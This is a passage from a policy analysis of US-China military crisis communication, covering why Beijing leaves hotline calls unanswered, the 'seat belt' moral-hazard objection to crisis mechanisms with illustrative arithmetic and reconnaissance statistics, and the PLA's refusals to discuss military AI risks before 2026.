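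Calls took days to arrange even in moments of fear. The October call took four days to set up, and the January one took place eight days after the PLA asked for it. Milley wrote that his requests took "days if not weeks" to coordinate and that he had no other way of reaching the PLA. Lower-ranking officials spoke sooner. The Pentagon's top China official and a Chinese major general held a video call on January 6, two days after the Pentagon asked for it.

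Beijing was clearly displeased with Washington throughout this period. Yet the PLA took the October call during a series of protests, and it asked for the January call 17 days after boycotting a meeting about safety at sea. It wanted to know whether an attack was coming, and Milley had some information about that.

### India, Vietnam and the Philippines

China Brief counts at least six hotlines at flashpoints along the disputed land border between China and India, which is about 2,100 miles long. The hotlines let battalion and brigade commanders talk immediately about any "irritant". The two armies set them up ad hoc, in response to conflict. The conversations concern local matters such as minor confrontations, which probably don't require a national position. The hotlines have not ended the confrontations, and *China’s Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen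 2023) records a deadly skirmish in June 2020 and more confrontations after it.

We can learn less from the Vietnamese case, because the line is new and has had no publicly known test. In 2024 China agreed to a link between Vietnam's navy and the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which China Brief interprets as a sign of good relations. China Brief classes it as a navy-to-navy line, but one end is in a theater command, so Beijing evidently does not object in principle to a foreign navy calling one. A year earlier, Admiral John Aquilino, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, had a standing request to talk at the theater-command level but was getting no answer, according to the Inquirer's *The China-US military chill*.

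On August 5, 2023, seven months after China and the Philippines agreed on a hotline, the Chinese coast guard fired water cannons at Philippine boats resupplying the Sierra Madre, a ship that Manila keeps at a disputed shoal. USIP's *Amid China Tensions, Philippines Relies on Alliances and Rule of Law* (2023) reports that a Philippine official described frantic attempts to use the hotline. The Philippine foreign ministry said it could not reach its Chinese counterpart "for several hours" during the incident, according to CNN Philippines' *China ‘unreachable’ during water cannon incident in West Philippine Sea*.

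Two details complicate the common claim that this incident proves Beijing ignores the line. In its protest, Manila asked China to show the same urgency that Manila shows when Beijing calls (Cupin, 2023, *China didn’t pick up phone during water cannon incident in West Philippine Sea*), so China does use the line when it has something to say. On December 10, 2023, during another resupply mission, Manila lodged a protest through the same mechanism while the boats were still at sea (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, 2023, *Statement of the DFA Spokesperson*). The channel was therefore open, though lodging a protest doesn't mean that Manila got an answer.

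In the August incident, the Chinese coast guard was doing what it had gone there to do, and the Philippine callers wanted it to stop. A few hours of silence may have let it finish. An accident poses a different problem, because both militaries are trying to work out who hit whom.

### How a report reaches Xi

Knowing how long Beijing needs to produce an answer helps in judging whether a silence is deliberate. The best recent account is the Quincy Institute manual of August 2026, which Michael Swaine wrote after more than 15 years of crisis simulations with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. Swaine cautions that outsiders understand this process poorly. For an incident that starts with a military action, he thinks it would likely run as follows.

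1. The frontline unit reports to one of the PLA's five theater commands.
2. The theater command reports to the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation.
3. That office reports to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the party body that coordinates foreign policy. Xi chairs it, but the official who heads its staff office is likely to take charge first and probably decides whether to tell Xi.
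4. If the matter is serious enough, Xi makes the key decisions, after consulting the Politburo Standing Committee, his personal advisers and senior officers.

A report can stall at the first step if the officers involved delay or soften it, and Swaine says that local units sometimes act without authorization. The third step depends on whether the incident is big enough. One well-informed Chinese participant told Swaine that Xi would probably get involved only if someone had died or shots had been fired, while others said the head of the staff office might decide.

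An American request for a call comes in at the second step. Milley's requests went from the defense attaché in Beijing to the Office for International Military Cooperation, which would also be waiting for the theater command's report. If the Americans are quick, their request could easily arrive before the office knows what happened. The office can't tell them much then, and it can't promise them a call with a general until the report has gone up two more levels and a decision has come back down.

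Insiders have told Swaine that senior civilian leaders can now probably watch real-time video from the scene, and that some urgent intelligence goes directly to them. He thinks decisions have become somewhat quicker and better coordinated since 2001. But the PLA is still likely to supply much of the early information, along with plans it has already drawn up, and both can narrow the civilian leaders' choices. An outsider can sometimes get around a blockage, as Prueher did in 2001 through two men close to Jiang. He recalled in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* that this worked partly because he had met each of them for tea before the collision.

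### Why Beijing stays silent

Some Chinese scholars say the silence is deliberate. Wang Xue of Nanjing University wrote in 2024 that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve", and that this pressure helps prevent accidental escalation. China Brief, which quotes the remark, also describes not using a hotline as a way to show displeasure. In Georgetown University's *When Countries Ghost Each Other*, Lunting Wu, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, calls such behavior "ghosting". Wu says Beijing does it when it believes another country has violated its core interests despite warnings.

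American officials have tended to see the silence as more calculated. The Biden administration believed China stayed silent to make American forces feel that operating near it was riskier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon*. Michael Green, Bush's former adviser, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous". This explanation is close to the argument that hotlines encourage American operations, but a government could use silence as a signal without believing that argument.

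The signaling explanation best fits the 2023 balloon refusal, because Beijing declined the call and then publicly said why. It also fits the dispute that summer over sanctions on Li Shangfu, which Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, compared to "a tiger that blocks the path", according to the Inquirer. It fits the first day of the 2001 collision less well, because a signal has to be recognizable and the White House couldn't tell whether China's silence meant anything. The contacts of late 2020 are also harder to explain as signaling. If displeasure were enough to stop calls, Li Zuocheng would not have spoken to Milley that October.

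China Brief's conclusion explains 2020 more neatly. It argues that Beijing answers when its leaders are worried and doesn't when they see no immediate threat of escalation. This is compatible with signaling, since a snub carries little risk when nobody expects a war. In Foreign Affairs' *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2025), Kurt Campbell similarly suggests that Chinese leaders may be playing down the risk of an inadvertent war. He describes a Chinese fighter that flew within ten feet of an American B-52 at night in October 2023, when the main military dialogues were still suspended.

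Outsiders usually have to infer what Chinese leaders feared from whether they answered, which makes China Brief's argument circular. Late 2020 is the only case here with separate evidence of fear, and it supports the argument, but other cases don't. Neither the 1999 crisis nor the 2001 crisis led to a prompt call, even though Jiang told the Politburo in 1999 that the bombing was absolutely critical, and in 2001 a Chinese pilot was dead and 24 Americans were in custody. Indian and Chinese officers also have lines for discussing quite minor matters.

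I would also be wary of this explanation as a guide for an American commander, because he may take silence as reassurance and carry on with what he was doing while Beijing is still deciding how to respond.

According to Swaine, Chinese leaders stay silent until they have agreed on the crisis's origins and trigger, the line they will take, and how they want things to look afterwards. In simulations, the Chinese players began by asking who was to blame and whether the event could plausibly be an accident. They also asked how close it was to Chinese territory or to a major political event, and whether a third country such as Japan was doing something at the same time.

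The Belgrade bombing fits this explanation well, and so does the first day of the 2001 crisis, when five conflicting reports reached Beijing. Swaine thinks Americans make such delays worse because they tend to treat the silence as hostile and push for an early call between presidents. That call can force the Chinese president into a rigid, accusatory stance before his government has decided on its position.

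The need to reach internal agreement can't explain why China refused a call in 2023, because a government that declines a call and gives a reason has already settled on a position. It is even less able to explain the 14 months that passed before the next call between defense chiefs. Beijing also had no need to investigate its own coast guard's use of water cannons. There is also some reason for caution about the evidence, because much of it comes from simulations, and a retired Chinese officer may prefer to tell Americans that his leaders are deliberating than that nobody dares to brief them.

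Victor Cha, a Korea specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, holds a view close to that last possibility. He told The Christian Science Monitor that the impulse in the Chinese system is to avoid blame and avoid taking bad news to the top. He doubts that the silence is tactical, and so disagrees with Green in the same article. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment stresses authority instead. According to China Brief, he thinks Chinese military officials are reluctant to start discussions with Americans without explicit permission from political leaders.

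David Sedney's account of Chinese staff who never called back supports both men. But the lack of authority seems to be partly a choice, since the party lets a battalion commander use a border hotline to talk to an Indian officer about a local confrontation. Campbell argues that the party guards its control over decisions in a crisis and sees confidence-building schemes as a threat to that control. If so, Chinese officers lack permission to talk to Americans because the party doesn't want them to have it, and a better telephone procedure won't change that.

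These explanations probably apply at different times. In the first hours, Beijing may have no agreed account and no one authorized to give one. After several days, a continued refusal to answer is more likely to be deliberate. The Philippine case is hard to classify because a few hours of silence fits almost any explanation.

### What to expect after an AI malfunction

If an American drone under AI control hit a Chinese patrol ship, or a Chinese uncrewed boat veered into an American destroyer, nobody would know at first whether the machine had malfunctioned or followed an order. The explanations for China's silences lead to different expectations about whether it would answer a hotline call then.

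| Reason for silence | American drone hits a Chinese ship | Chinese boat hits an American ship |
|---|---|---|
| Signaling | Beijing refuses the call and complains publicly about US operations | An earlier answer, unless Beijing blames the destroyer for being there |
| Little perceived danger | No answer if the damage is minor; quick contact if it looks like the start of an attack | Quick contact if Beijing expects retaliation |
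| No internal agreement | Silence until leaders decide whether it was an accident | The same, plus a wait while the PLA finds out what its own system did |
| Fear and lack of authority | The report moves up quickly, but junior officials won't discuss it | The unit delays or disguises the report |

If Swaine is right, ambiguity about an incident does the most to delay China's answer. His Chinese players wanted to know who was to blame and whether the event was plausibly an accident, and an AI malfunction makes both questions harder to answer. Investigators can question a surviving pilot after a collision between crewed aircraft, but after a software failure they need the machine's logs, which its owner may not want to share. Swaine also warns that AI can shorten decision times, so Washington might be less willing to wait just when Beijing needs longer.

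The threshold for involving Xi could also matter. If he hears only about incidents with deaths or gunfire, a collision between two uncrewed vessels might go no higher than the foreign affairs staff. That could help, because officials could settle it without putting the prestige of two presidents at stake. But if those officials have no permission to talk to Americans, they could neither resolve the incident nor return a US call.

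An American official waiting for an answer may be able to tell whether Beijing has reached a decision. A public accusation followed by a flat refusal suggests that it has. Vague promises to call back, or conflicting statements from the foreign ministry and the PLA, suggest that it is still deciding, in which case more facts from the American side may help.

Those facts would have to be believable, though, and the Belgrade bombing is a discouraging precedent. In 1999 the United States also gave a technical explanation, blaming an out-of-date map. Clinton apologized, promised an investigation and eventually reached Jiang by phone, but Kamphausen writes that Beijing still believes the bombing was deliberate.

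## Why do Chinese strategists say crisis mechanisms protect American operations, and are they right?

Bureaucratic delay and deliberate signaling help explain why Beijing leaves a particular call unanswered, but many Chinese strategists also object to hotlines and codes of conduct in principle. They think these make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and so encourage operations that Beijing wants to stop.

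Hu Bo, who directs the Center for Maritime Strategy Studies at Peking University, wrote in Tsinghua CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023) that in Beijing's eyes, a code of conduct for military encounters would be "like giving seat belts to speeders". A seat belt protects a driver who is speeding and may encourage him to go faster. Economists would call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when something makes accidents less harmful.

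### Who makes the argument

By Hu's count, Chinese and American forces meet more than ten times a day in the waters around China, and they rarely meet near the United States. Rules that make those meetings safer therefore mostly help the American forces that travel there. In a 2021 article that China Brief translated, Hu wrote that major powers always have a second purpose in crisis management, which is to limit the adversary with little effort while keeping their own forces free to act. That presumably applies to China too.

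Zhou Bo, the retired PLA senior colonel, sounds more indignant, complaining that the Americans want China to "ensure their so-called 'security' when they challenge China". David Santoro, president of the Pacific Forum, a Honolulu research institute, quotes the line in Asia Times and has heard much the same in unofficial dialogues. Chinese participants there insist that Washington can't create dangers for Beijing and then ask for its help with them.

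The defense ministry has made a related complaint. According to Haenle, its spokesman Tan Kefei said in 2021 that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it kept adding forces in the region. Tan was accusing Washington of hypocrisy, but he did not say that a hotline would bring more forces.

Tong Zhao comes closest to describing moral hazard as an official belief. In a remark quoted by China Brief, he says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", especially close-range surveillance. In a June 2024 interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, he added that much of China's reluctance comes from a disagreement about what counts as risky behavior. An American commander sees the danger as starting when a fighter closes in on a surveillance plane, while a Chinese commander is more likely to think it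 started when the surveillance plane arrived.

The claim that a channel would lead to more flights is easier to find in outsiders' accounts of Chinese thinking than in Chinese officials' own statements. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, say the PLA sees American proposals for new channels as an excuse for provocative activity near China. Fortune reported that Chinese leaders see the hotline as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. These accounts are similar enough that the belief is probably real, but they can't establish how strongly Xi or the few people around him hold it.

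The argument contains three claims, and one could be true while the others are false.

- **A channel lowers the cost of close-in reconnaissance, and so invites more of it.** An American commander who sends a plane toward Hainan has to consider that a collision could become another 2001. If a phone call could settle the matter in an afternoon, each flight would carry less risk, and he might order more of them or send them closer.

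- **Uncertainty restrains Washington.** Susan Thornton, a former acting head of the State Department's East Asia bureau, explains this best in an essay for the Stimson Center. China's defense relies heavily on ambiguity about what it can do and how it would respond, above all over Taiwan. Beijing worries that if Washington knew more, it would take bigger risks. The Quincy Institute manual lists the same idea among the PLA's own arguments. Haenle found that Chinese preference for deterrence over dialogue had grown along with confidence in missiles that could destroy American ships and aircraft near China.

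- **Managing incidents leaves their cause untouched.** Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in 2017 that such measures can't address the "deeper or more fundamental contradictions" between two countries. Their article was about nuclear trust, but Chinese officers have applied the thought to ships and planes. At the end of 2021 they used the maritime talks to argue that more rules would not help, and that the remedy was for the US military to stop operating within the first island chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula.

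### An invented example

Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how a hotline could make war less likely and still be a bad deal for Beijing.

Suppose the United States conducts 1,000 operations a year near China. Each has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident, and each incident has a 10% chance of escalating. Multiplying these gives 0.1 expected escalations a year, or one every ten years. Then suppose the two sides set up a channel that halves the chance of escalation to 5%, and the United States, feeling safer, increases its operations to 1,500.

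| | No channel | Channel, 1,500 operations | Channel, 2,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chance that an incident escalates | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected escalations a year | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.1 |

With 1,500 operations, the danger falls by a quarter, even though China sees 50% more operations and incidents. The break-even point is 2,000 operations, above which the extra activity outweighs the benefit of the channel and both countries are in more danger than before.

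The break-even point depends on how well the channel works, not on how often incidents happen, as long as that rate stays the same. A channel that reduced the chance of escalation by a fifth would break even at 1,250 operations, while one that reduced it by nine-tenths would break even at 10,000. The Chinese objection is therefore strongest against a hotline that reassures American commanders but does little in a crisis.

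The Chinese argument also gets stronger if American crews fly closer as well as more often. If the chance of an incident per operation rose from 0.1% to 0.15% as operations increased to 1,500, expected escalations would be 0.1125 a year, more than with no channel.

Whether Beijing should refuse the channel in the original example depends on how bad it thinks an escalation would be. Each year the channel adds 500 operations and prevents 0.025 escalations. If every operation does China equal harm, refusing makes sense when one escalation would do less harm than 20,000 operations, or 20 years of flights at the original rate. A repeat of the 2001 standoff might well do less harm than that, but a war with the United States surely would not.

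Beijing could rationally refuse a channel that makes war less likely only if it thinks nearly all escalations would stop far short of war. It may think that. Santoro describes a deep-seated Chinese belief that Beijing can control crises and even conventional wars, with nuclear weapons as the one exception. If that belief is wrong, refusing the channel is a mistake even by Beijing's own standards.

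The seat-belt comparison also leaves out China's large influence on how often incidents happen. Chinese pilots decide how close to fly to American planes, so Beijing could make incidents rarer without any crisis channel by telling its pilots to keep their distance, or more common by telling them to close in.

### Did American operations increase when the talks resumed?

If channels embolden the United States, its operations should have fallen or leveled off after Beijing cancelled the military talks in August 2022, and risen after the talks resumed in January 2024. The most useful yearly figures come from the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a Chinese source that Hu founded in 2019 and still directs.

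Hu told the podcaster Zichen Wang, in Wang's *Transcript*, that SCSPI collects the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, along with commercial data and other open sources. SCSPI may miss planes that don't broadcast, and it calls its own statistics incomplete. It strongly disapproves of the operations, so any bias is probably toward finding more of them.

The 2024 figures come from SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2025), which found no significant increase in reconnaissance flights compared with 2022 or 2023. The 2025 figures come from the edition that SCSPI published in June 2026.

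| Year | State of the military talks | US reconnaissance sorties in the South China Sea | US warship transits of the Taiwan Strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Held | No figure | 12 |
| 2022 | Cancelled in August | About 1,000 | 9 |
| 2023 | Suspended all year | About 1,000 | 6 |
| 2024 | Resumed | About 1,000 | 5 |
| 2025 | Continued | About 1,200 | 3 |

The cleanest comparison is between 2023, when the talks were suspended all year, and 2024, when they were running again. The number of American reconnaissance flights stayed about the same, and SCSPI credited the Americans with "greater risk-control awareness" in 2024, saying they had cut back on provocative flights. If the talks created moral hazard, the flights should have become more frequent or more provocative after the talks resumed.

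The increase of about a fifth in 2025 fits the argument better, but SCSPI attributes it mainly to drones and to air bases in the Philippines. The Americans also had more to watch, since *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese military activity rose that year in the South China Sea, in the Taiwan Strait and near Japan. Even if the resumed talks caused the whole increase, a channel that cut the chance of escalation by more than a sixth would still have made both sides safer, provided each flight was otherwise no riskier than before.

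Other operations moved in different directions:

- American surveillance and survey ships spent 706 ship-days in the South China Sea in 2024, far more than the year before, and only 197 in 2025. The talks continued throughout, so they can hardly explain both the rise and the fall.
- Freedom-of-navigation operations are voyages or flights meant to challenge a maritime claim that Washington considers excessive. SCSPI counted two in 2024 and two in 2025 that came within 12 nautical miles of Chinese-held features. It counted one in 2015, and 2024 was the lowest year since then.
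- Bao (2026), in *Taking Maritime Hegemony and "Double Standards" to the Extreme*, found no public report of such an operation against China in the first seven months of 2026. He cautions that less visible kinds may have gone ahead, and Hu says the US publishes too little for anyone to count those.

Much of this probably reflects how many ships and planes were available. SCSPI's full report for 2024 describes how the American navy kept moving carriers to the Middle East while amphibious ships were stuck in maintenance. If American forces are already near the limit of what they can send, a better hotline won't lead to many more flights.

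The effect could also show up in how close the planes fly, which the totals don't measure. Hu (2022), in *The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S.*, objects to a flight on September 4, 2021, that came within 20 nautical miles of China's territorial sea baseline, and to another in November that came within 16. Both were outside the 12-mile territorial limit. The two militaries were still holding regular talks that autumn, so the flights are consistent with moral hazard, but two examples can't show a trend.

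These figures can't show what would happen with a hotline that worked, because the two militaries have not had one. Zhao's account of Chinese fears refers to *effective* hotlines, so that version of the fear remains untested. Beijing had shown in 2001 and 2023 that it might not talk, and it kept refusing some contacts after the talks resumed. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) records that in late 2024 the PLA turned down both a call with the top American officer and a meeting with the defense secretary. An American commander would have been foolish to take more risks because the existing hotline was there.

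There is even less evidence on the effect of the 2014 memoranda. SCSPI did not exist then, and the Pentagon's published count of risky intercepts gives a single total for the decade before 2021. SCSPI says American activity has grown since 2009, which would mean the growth started five years before the memoranda. It also started a year after the agreement on the Defense Telephone Link, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the link contributed.

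### Did the risk of a collision restrain the Americans?

Chinese intercepts of American planes came close to testing the claim about uncertainty, though China probably didn't intend them as a test. In October 2023 Ely Ratner of the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American planes since the fall of 2021, more than in the decade before. According to a Pentagon news story carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, the total included reckless maneuvers, close approaches, and the release of flares or chaff, metal strips that confuse radar.

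One problem with the count is that the Pentagon itself decided which intercepts were risky, though it declassified images and video of some, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Admiral Aquilino of Indo-Pacific Command conceded that not all 180 were unsafe and unprofessional, according to The Washington Times (2023), but called them all "really concerning". In one, a fighter flew 15 feet from another aircraft's wing for 45 minutes. If Hu is right that the two militaries meet more than ten times a day, the 180 intercepts are at most about 2.5% of encounters, and both governments agree that most encounters are safe.

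Still, the increase was large, and Ratner thought Beijing had ordered it. He called it a "centralized campaign" to force a change in American operations, according to KTVZ's *China's unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*. If he was right, Beijing spent two years making American flights more dangerous, and it kept the military talks shut down for more than half of that time. Washington had good reason to feel uncertain, yet SCSPI's count of reconnaissance flights in the South China Sea held steady at about 1,000 a year.

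US warship transits of the Taiwan Strait fell from 12 in 2021 to six in 2023, and publicized voyages near Chinese-held reefs also became rarer. A Chinese strategist could cite both as evidence that uncertainty restrains Washington. But the transits were already falling before the campaign, from 15 in 2020, and they kept falling after the intercepts dropped off. The flights might also have increased without the pressure, but if uncertainty restrains Washington, two years of close passes should have produced stronger evidence of it.

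The campaign of dangerous intercepts ended before any of the military talks resumed. On December 18, 2023, Aquilino said there had been none since Biden and Xi met in mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *US Says China Curbs 'Dangerous' Military Acts After Xi Met Biden* (2023). The two countries' top officers didn't speak until three days later, the policy talks resumed in January, and the maritime talks followed in April. By then, another American officer was describing a reduction in unsafe behavior over several months, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*.

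The increase also came first, beginning in the fall of 2021, nearly a year before Beijing cancelled the talks. So the channels seem to have had little effect on how Chinese pilots behaved. A political decision in Beijing most likely explains their behavior. If so, this weakens both the American view that the talks restrain Chinese pilots and the Chinese fear that they protect American operations.

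### "Where international law allows"

The United States answers the moral hazard argument by saying that its operations are lawful and would continue with or without a hotline. After a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American B-52 in October 2023, Pacific Air Forces' *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea* accused the PLA of trying to impede operations conducted "where international law allows". Garamone's *Defense Leaders See Increase in Risky Chinese Intercepts* reported that American officials also say their ships and planes operate this way all over the world.

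The Pentagon's latest report on freedom of navigation offers some support for that. In the year to September 2025, American forces challenged 32 maritime claims by 17 governments, including four by China and four by Vietnam. Two of the Chinese claims are that foreign warships need permission to pass through China's territorial sea and that foreign militaries need approval to conduct surveys in its exclusive economic zone.

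Chinese writers answer on two levels. The legal answer is that lawful navigation doesn't cover surveillance on this scale. SCSPI argues that thousands of close-in reconnaissance operations violate the principle of peaceful use of the seas. Bao adds that the United States is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and enforces it selectively, since 11 of the 17 governments it challenged were Asian, and it last challenged the Philippines, its ally, in fiscal 2018. Hu concedes in his 2023 article that the law is vague and contains few provisions on peacetime military operations. The two governments therefore disagree about what the law permits, which makes it hard to agree on who is violating it.

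The political argument is that the operations are provocative even if they are legal. Because most of the encounters happen near China, Hu thinks Washington should accommodate Beijing's security concerns instead of blaming it for resisting crisis management. Thornton also notes that American and Soviet forces met around the world, and that their agreements covered activities both sides carried out to a roughly equal extent. An agreement to protect surveillance planes near China would help the United States much more than China.

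The Chinese position contains a tension, however, because if the Americans really would fly anyway, a hotline can't cause more flights. In the invented example, operations would stay at 1,000 while expected escalations would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, so China would face a lower risk of escalation without extra surveillance. The remaining objection would be one of principle. Haenle heard from some Chinese scholars that operational talks amount to endorsing the operations. A government might care a great deal about that, but the objection concerns status, not the risk of a collision.

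Hu describes the PLA's practice as milder than the official line. He told Wang that China dislikes close-in reconnaissance politically, but that in most cases its forces just follow and monitor the planes, and object when they come too close or behave too aggressively. He has also written that China has neither the ability nor a serious intention to drive American forces out of the Western Pacific. If he is right, the two militaries have room to negotiate over distance and behavior, even if the demand that the US military leave the first island chain won't be met.

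### Prevention or management

Chinese strategists are right that hotlines don't remove the cause of incidents, but few people on the American side would disagree. Hotlines are for the hours after a collision. The dispute is over whether the two militaries should improve them before settling what caused the collision.

The PLA's 2020 textbook *Science of Military Strategy* teaches officers that skill lies more in avoiding "unfavorable crises" than in intervening once one has begun. Because the PLA believes American forces cause the crises, Morris and Marcrum take this to mean that the United States has to remove the cause. The word "unfavorable" is a little worrying, since it implies that the PLA might not try as hard to prevent a crisis that suited it.

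This disagreement has held up the talks for years. Hu (2022) writes in *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management* that China wants the maritime meetings to cover sovereignty and national security as well as safe operation, while the Americans want to focus mainly on safety. Both sides had become less willing to compromise on the agenda. Swaine's manual for the Quincy Institute describes the same problem in the official crisis talks. The American participants accept that causes matter, but they don't want to spend the meeting on basic policy, which officers have no power to change.

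The two sides have at least begun to discuss vocabulary. Their crisis communications group first met in October 2020 to compare ideas of crisis prevention and management. Zhou Bo noted in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that the subject was now "crisis", not just "accidents". In June 2024 the two militaries held a first working group on terms and translations.

Swaine proposes that senior officials discuss the policies that cause crises while a lower-level group of defense and foreign policy officials works on defusing crises, with some people sitting on both groups. This would let officers improve a hotline without first settling the future of Taiwan. But Beijing could suspend the lower-level group whenever the senior talks went badly, much as it cancelled the maritime talks over Pelosi's visit.

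Chinese officials' definition of prevention also leaves out China's own conduct. A collision near China requires an American plane to be there, but it also requires a Chinese fighter to come within a few feet of it. Santoro finds little sign that Beijing thinks its own actions can create a crisis. Yet the quickest prevention on record came in late 2023, when China reduced dangerous intercepts on its own while American reconnaissance continued.

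### Chinese scholars who want more channels

People who make the seat-belt argument don't necessarily want to get rid of crisis mechanisms. In the same article, Hu proposes new lines between fleets, theater commands and joint staffs, because officers at those levels would be involved in a crisis within hours. Liu Mei, another Chinese scholar, has called for a hotline between the two coast guards, according to China Brief. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at the PLA's National Defense University, wanted high-level exchanges to resume in 2021. Zhou Bo has urged both militaries to adopt agreements like those Washington and Moscow reached during the Cold War. In Chan's report on the idea, a former Pentagon official who had managed relations with the PLA was skeptical.

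Zhang Tuosheng, a researcher at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, goes into the most detail. In *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, Zhang (2025) calls for using the existing hotlines more often and with less notice, both before and during a crisis, and for resuming the joint staff dialogue. But he shares the wider Chinese complaint. He writes that any agreed definition of crisis management should give prevention the more important place, and that China can't accept an American approach of creating a crisis and then demanding help in managing it. His example is Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which didn't involve reconnaissance or hotlines.

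These scholars don't make policy, and those who write in English for American readers may be more conciliatory than their colleagues. But they show that a Chinese strategist can believe crisis mechanisms create moral hazard and still want a better hotline, if the United States also accepts some restraint or the hotline covers places where China has fewer objections.

Hu would phase in the arrangements by geography, starting on the high seas, where sovereignty isn't in dispute, and extending them to the South China Sea, the East China Sea and the Taiwan Strait once the two militaries had built up practice and trust. He says several meetings of Chinese and American experts have reached the same conclusion. A channel limited to the high seas would largely avoid the moral hazard problem, because it wouldn't protect the flights that Beijing most resents.

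The arrangement would also not cover most of the dangerous situations. Hu's own list of what causes confrontations has four items: American approaches to the mainland and Hainan, voyages near the Paracel Islands, voyages near Chinese-held reefs in the Spratlys and Scarborough Shoal, and each side's spying on the other's exercises. Only the last is likely to happen on the uncontested high seas. The arrangement would have to build trust there for years before it extended to the places where a collision is likely.

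But China may come to want this protection for its own crews. In July 2024, Chinese and Russian bombers flew together into the air defense identification zone off Alaska for the first time, and Lin and colleagues found that Chinese forces were more active beyond the first island chain in 2025. A Chinese bomber crew near Alaska is in much the same position as an American crew near Hainan, and if an American fighter hit their plane, Beijing would be trying to call Washington.

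## How did this attitude affect attempts to discuss military AI before 2026?

The Pentagon twice asked to put the risks of military AI on the agenda of its talks with the PLA, and the PLA refused both times. Gregory Allen made this public in May 2022 in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He had just joined CSIS from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office that promoted AI in the armed forces, where he had been director of strategy and policy.

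Allen does not report any reason from the PLA for the refusals. They may reflect the seat-belt argument applied to a new technology, but secrecy explains them at least as well.

### The two requests

Allen illustrates the Pentagon's worry with a hypothetical case in which a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI wrongly reports an American surprise attack, and China launches what it believes is a counterattack. Making American systems safer would not prevent this. In an interview for Schneider and Zhang's *China + AI = Military Advantage?* (2023), Allen said the Pentagon is normally happy for a rival's equipment to fail, except when the failure could start a fight by accident. He added that the Chinese "always refused that overture".

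Allen gives no dates for the requests, but his career narrows them down. He joined the center in September 2019 as chief of strategy and communications, according to CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (2019). He says the requests were made while he was director of strategy and policy, a title he took later. CSIS (2022) announced on April 14, 2022 that he had left for his new job. Both refusals therefore fall within a window of about 31 months, probably not at the very start.

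Allen also doesn't name the meeting. The obvious candidate is the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which took place in January 2020 and September 2021 and then not until January 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks*. The two earlier rounds could correspond to the two refusals. The Department of Defense's *Readout of U.S. - PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2021) doesn't mention AI. The PLA may have kept it off the agenda, or the Americans may have raised it elsewhere, such as in the maritime talks or the new crisis communications group.

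In March 2021, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended a strategic dialogue with China among military, diplomatic and security officials. American participants would use the dialogue to stress the danger of deploying unsafe systems and the need for rigorous testing, and both sides would discuss how a conventional conflict might escalate. The commission's action plan also proposed insulating the dialogue from the politics of the wider relationship.

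Allen cites the recommendation but doesn't say it prompted either request. It could have prompted a request in September 2021, but not one in January 2020, more than a year before the recommendation was made.

The commission acknowledged that China had resisted a strategic dialogue for nearly a decade. But it saw Chinese experts' active participation in unofficial dialogues, known as Track 2, as increasing evidence that China now wanted formal talks on military AI. Their participation turned out to be a poor predictor of what the PLA would do.

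### What the PLA had not agreed to

Those experts had said encouraging things. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general (a different Allen from the Pentagon official), helped lead three one-day Track 2 meetings on military AI between October 2019 and October 2020. The participants discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI weapons, and whether governments should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. The Chinese side proposed sorting weapons into five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated.

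In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), Fu called for official US–China talks on norms for AI and warned that the weaknesses of machine learning could escalate international crises. Zhou Bo, the PLA senior colonel, had argued in the New York Times that year that the two militaries would need more rules, including on AI. In November 2021, the Global Times ran a headline crediting China with being the first to urge regulation of military AI at the United Nations.

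John Allen cautioned in the joint article that the experts' shared views were not necessarily those of their governments. Gregory Allen goes a little further, saying that nobody should assume the PLA agrees with what a participant in an unofficial dialogue says, even if that participant is a PLA general. Generals may take part because many Chinese universities that are allowed to speak publicly on security have military ties.

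The foreign ministry's statements don't commit the PLA. The ministry belongs to the government and the PLA to the party, and their chains of command meet only at Xi. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the ministry has neither the rank nor the technical capacity to direct the PLA. The military follows AI separately, through the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm, which watches for commercial breakthroughs and connects them with military users. A Chinese diplomat in Geneva can therefore describe the country's principles without knowing which systems the PLA is testing.

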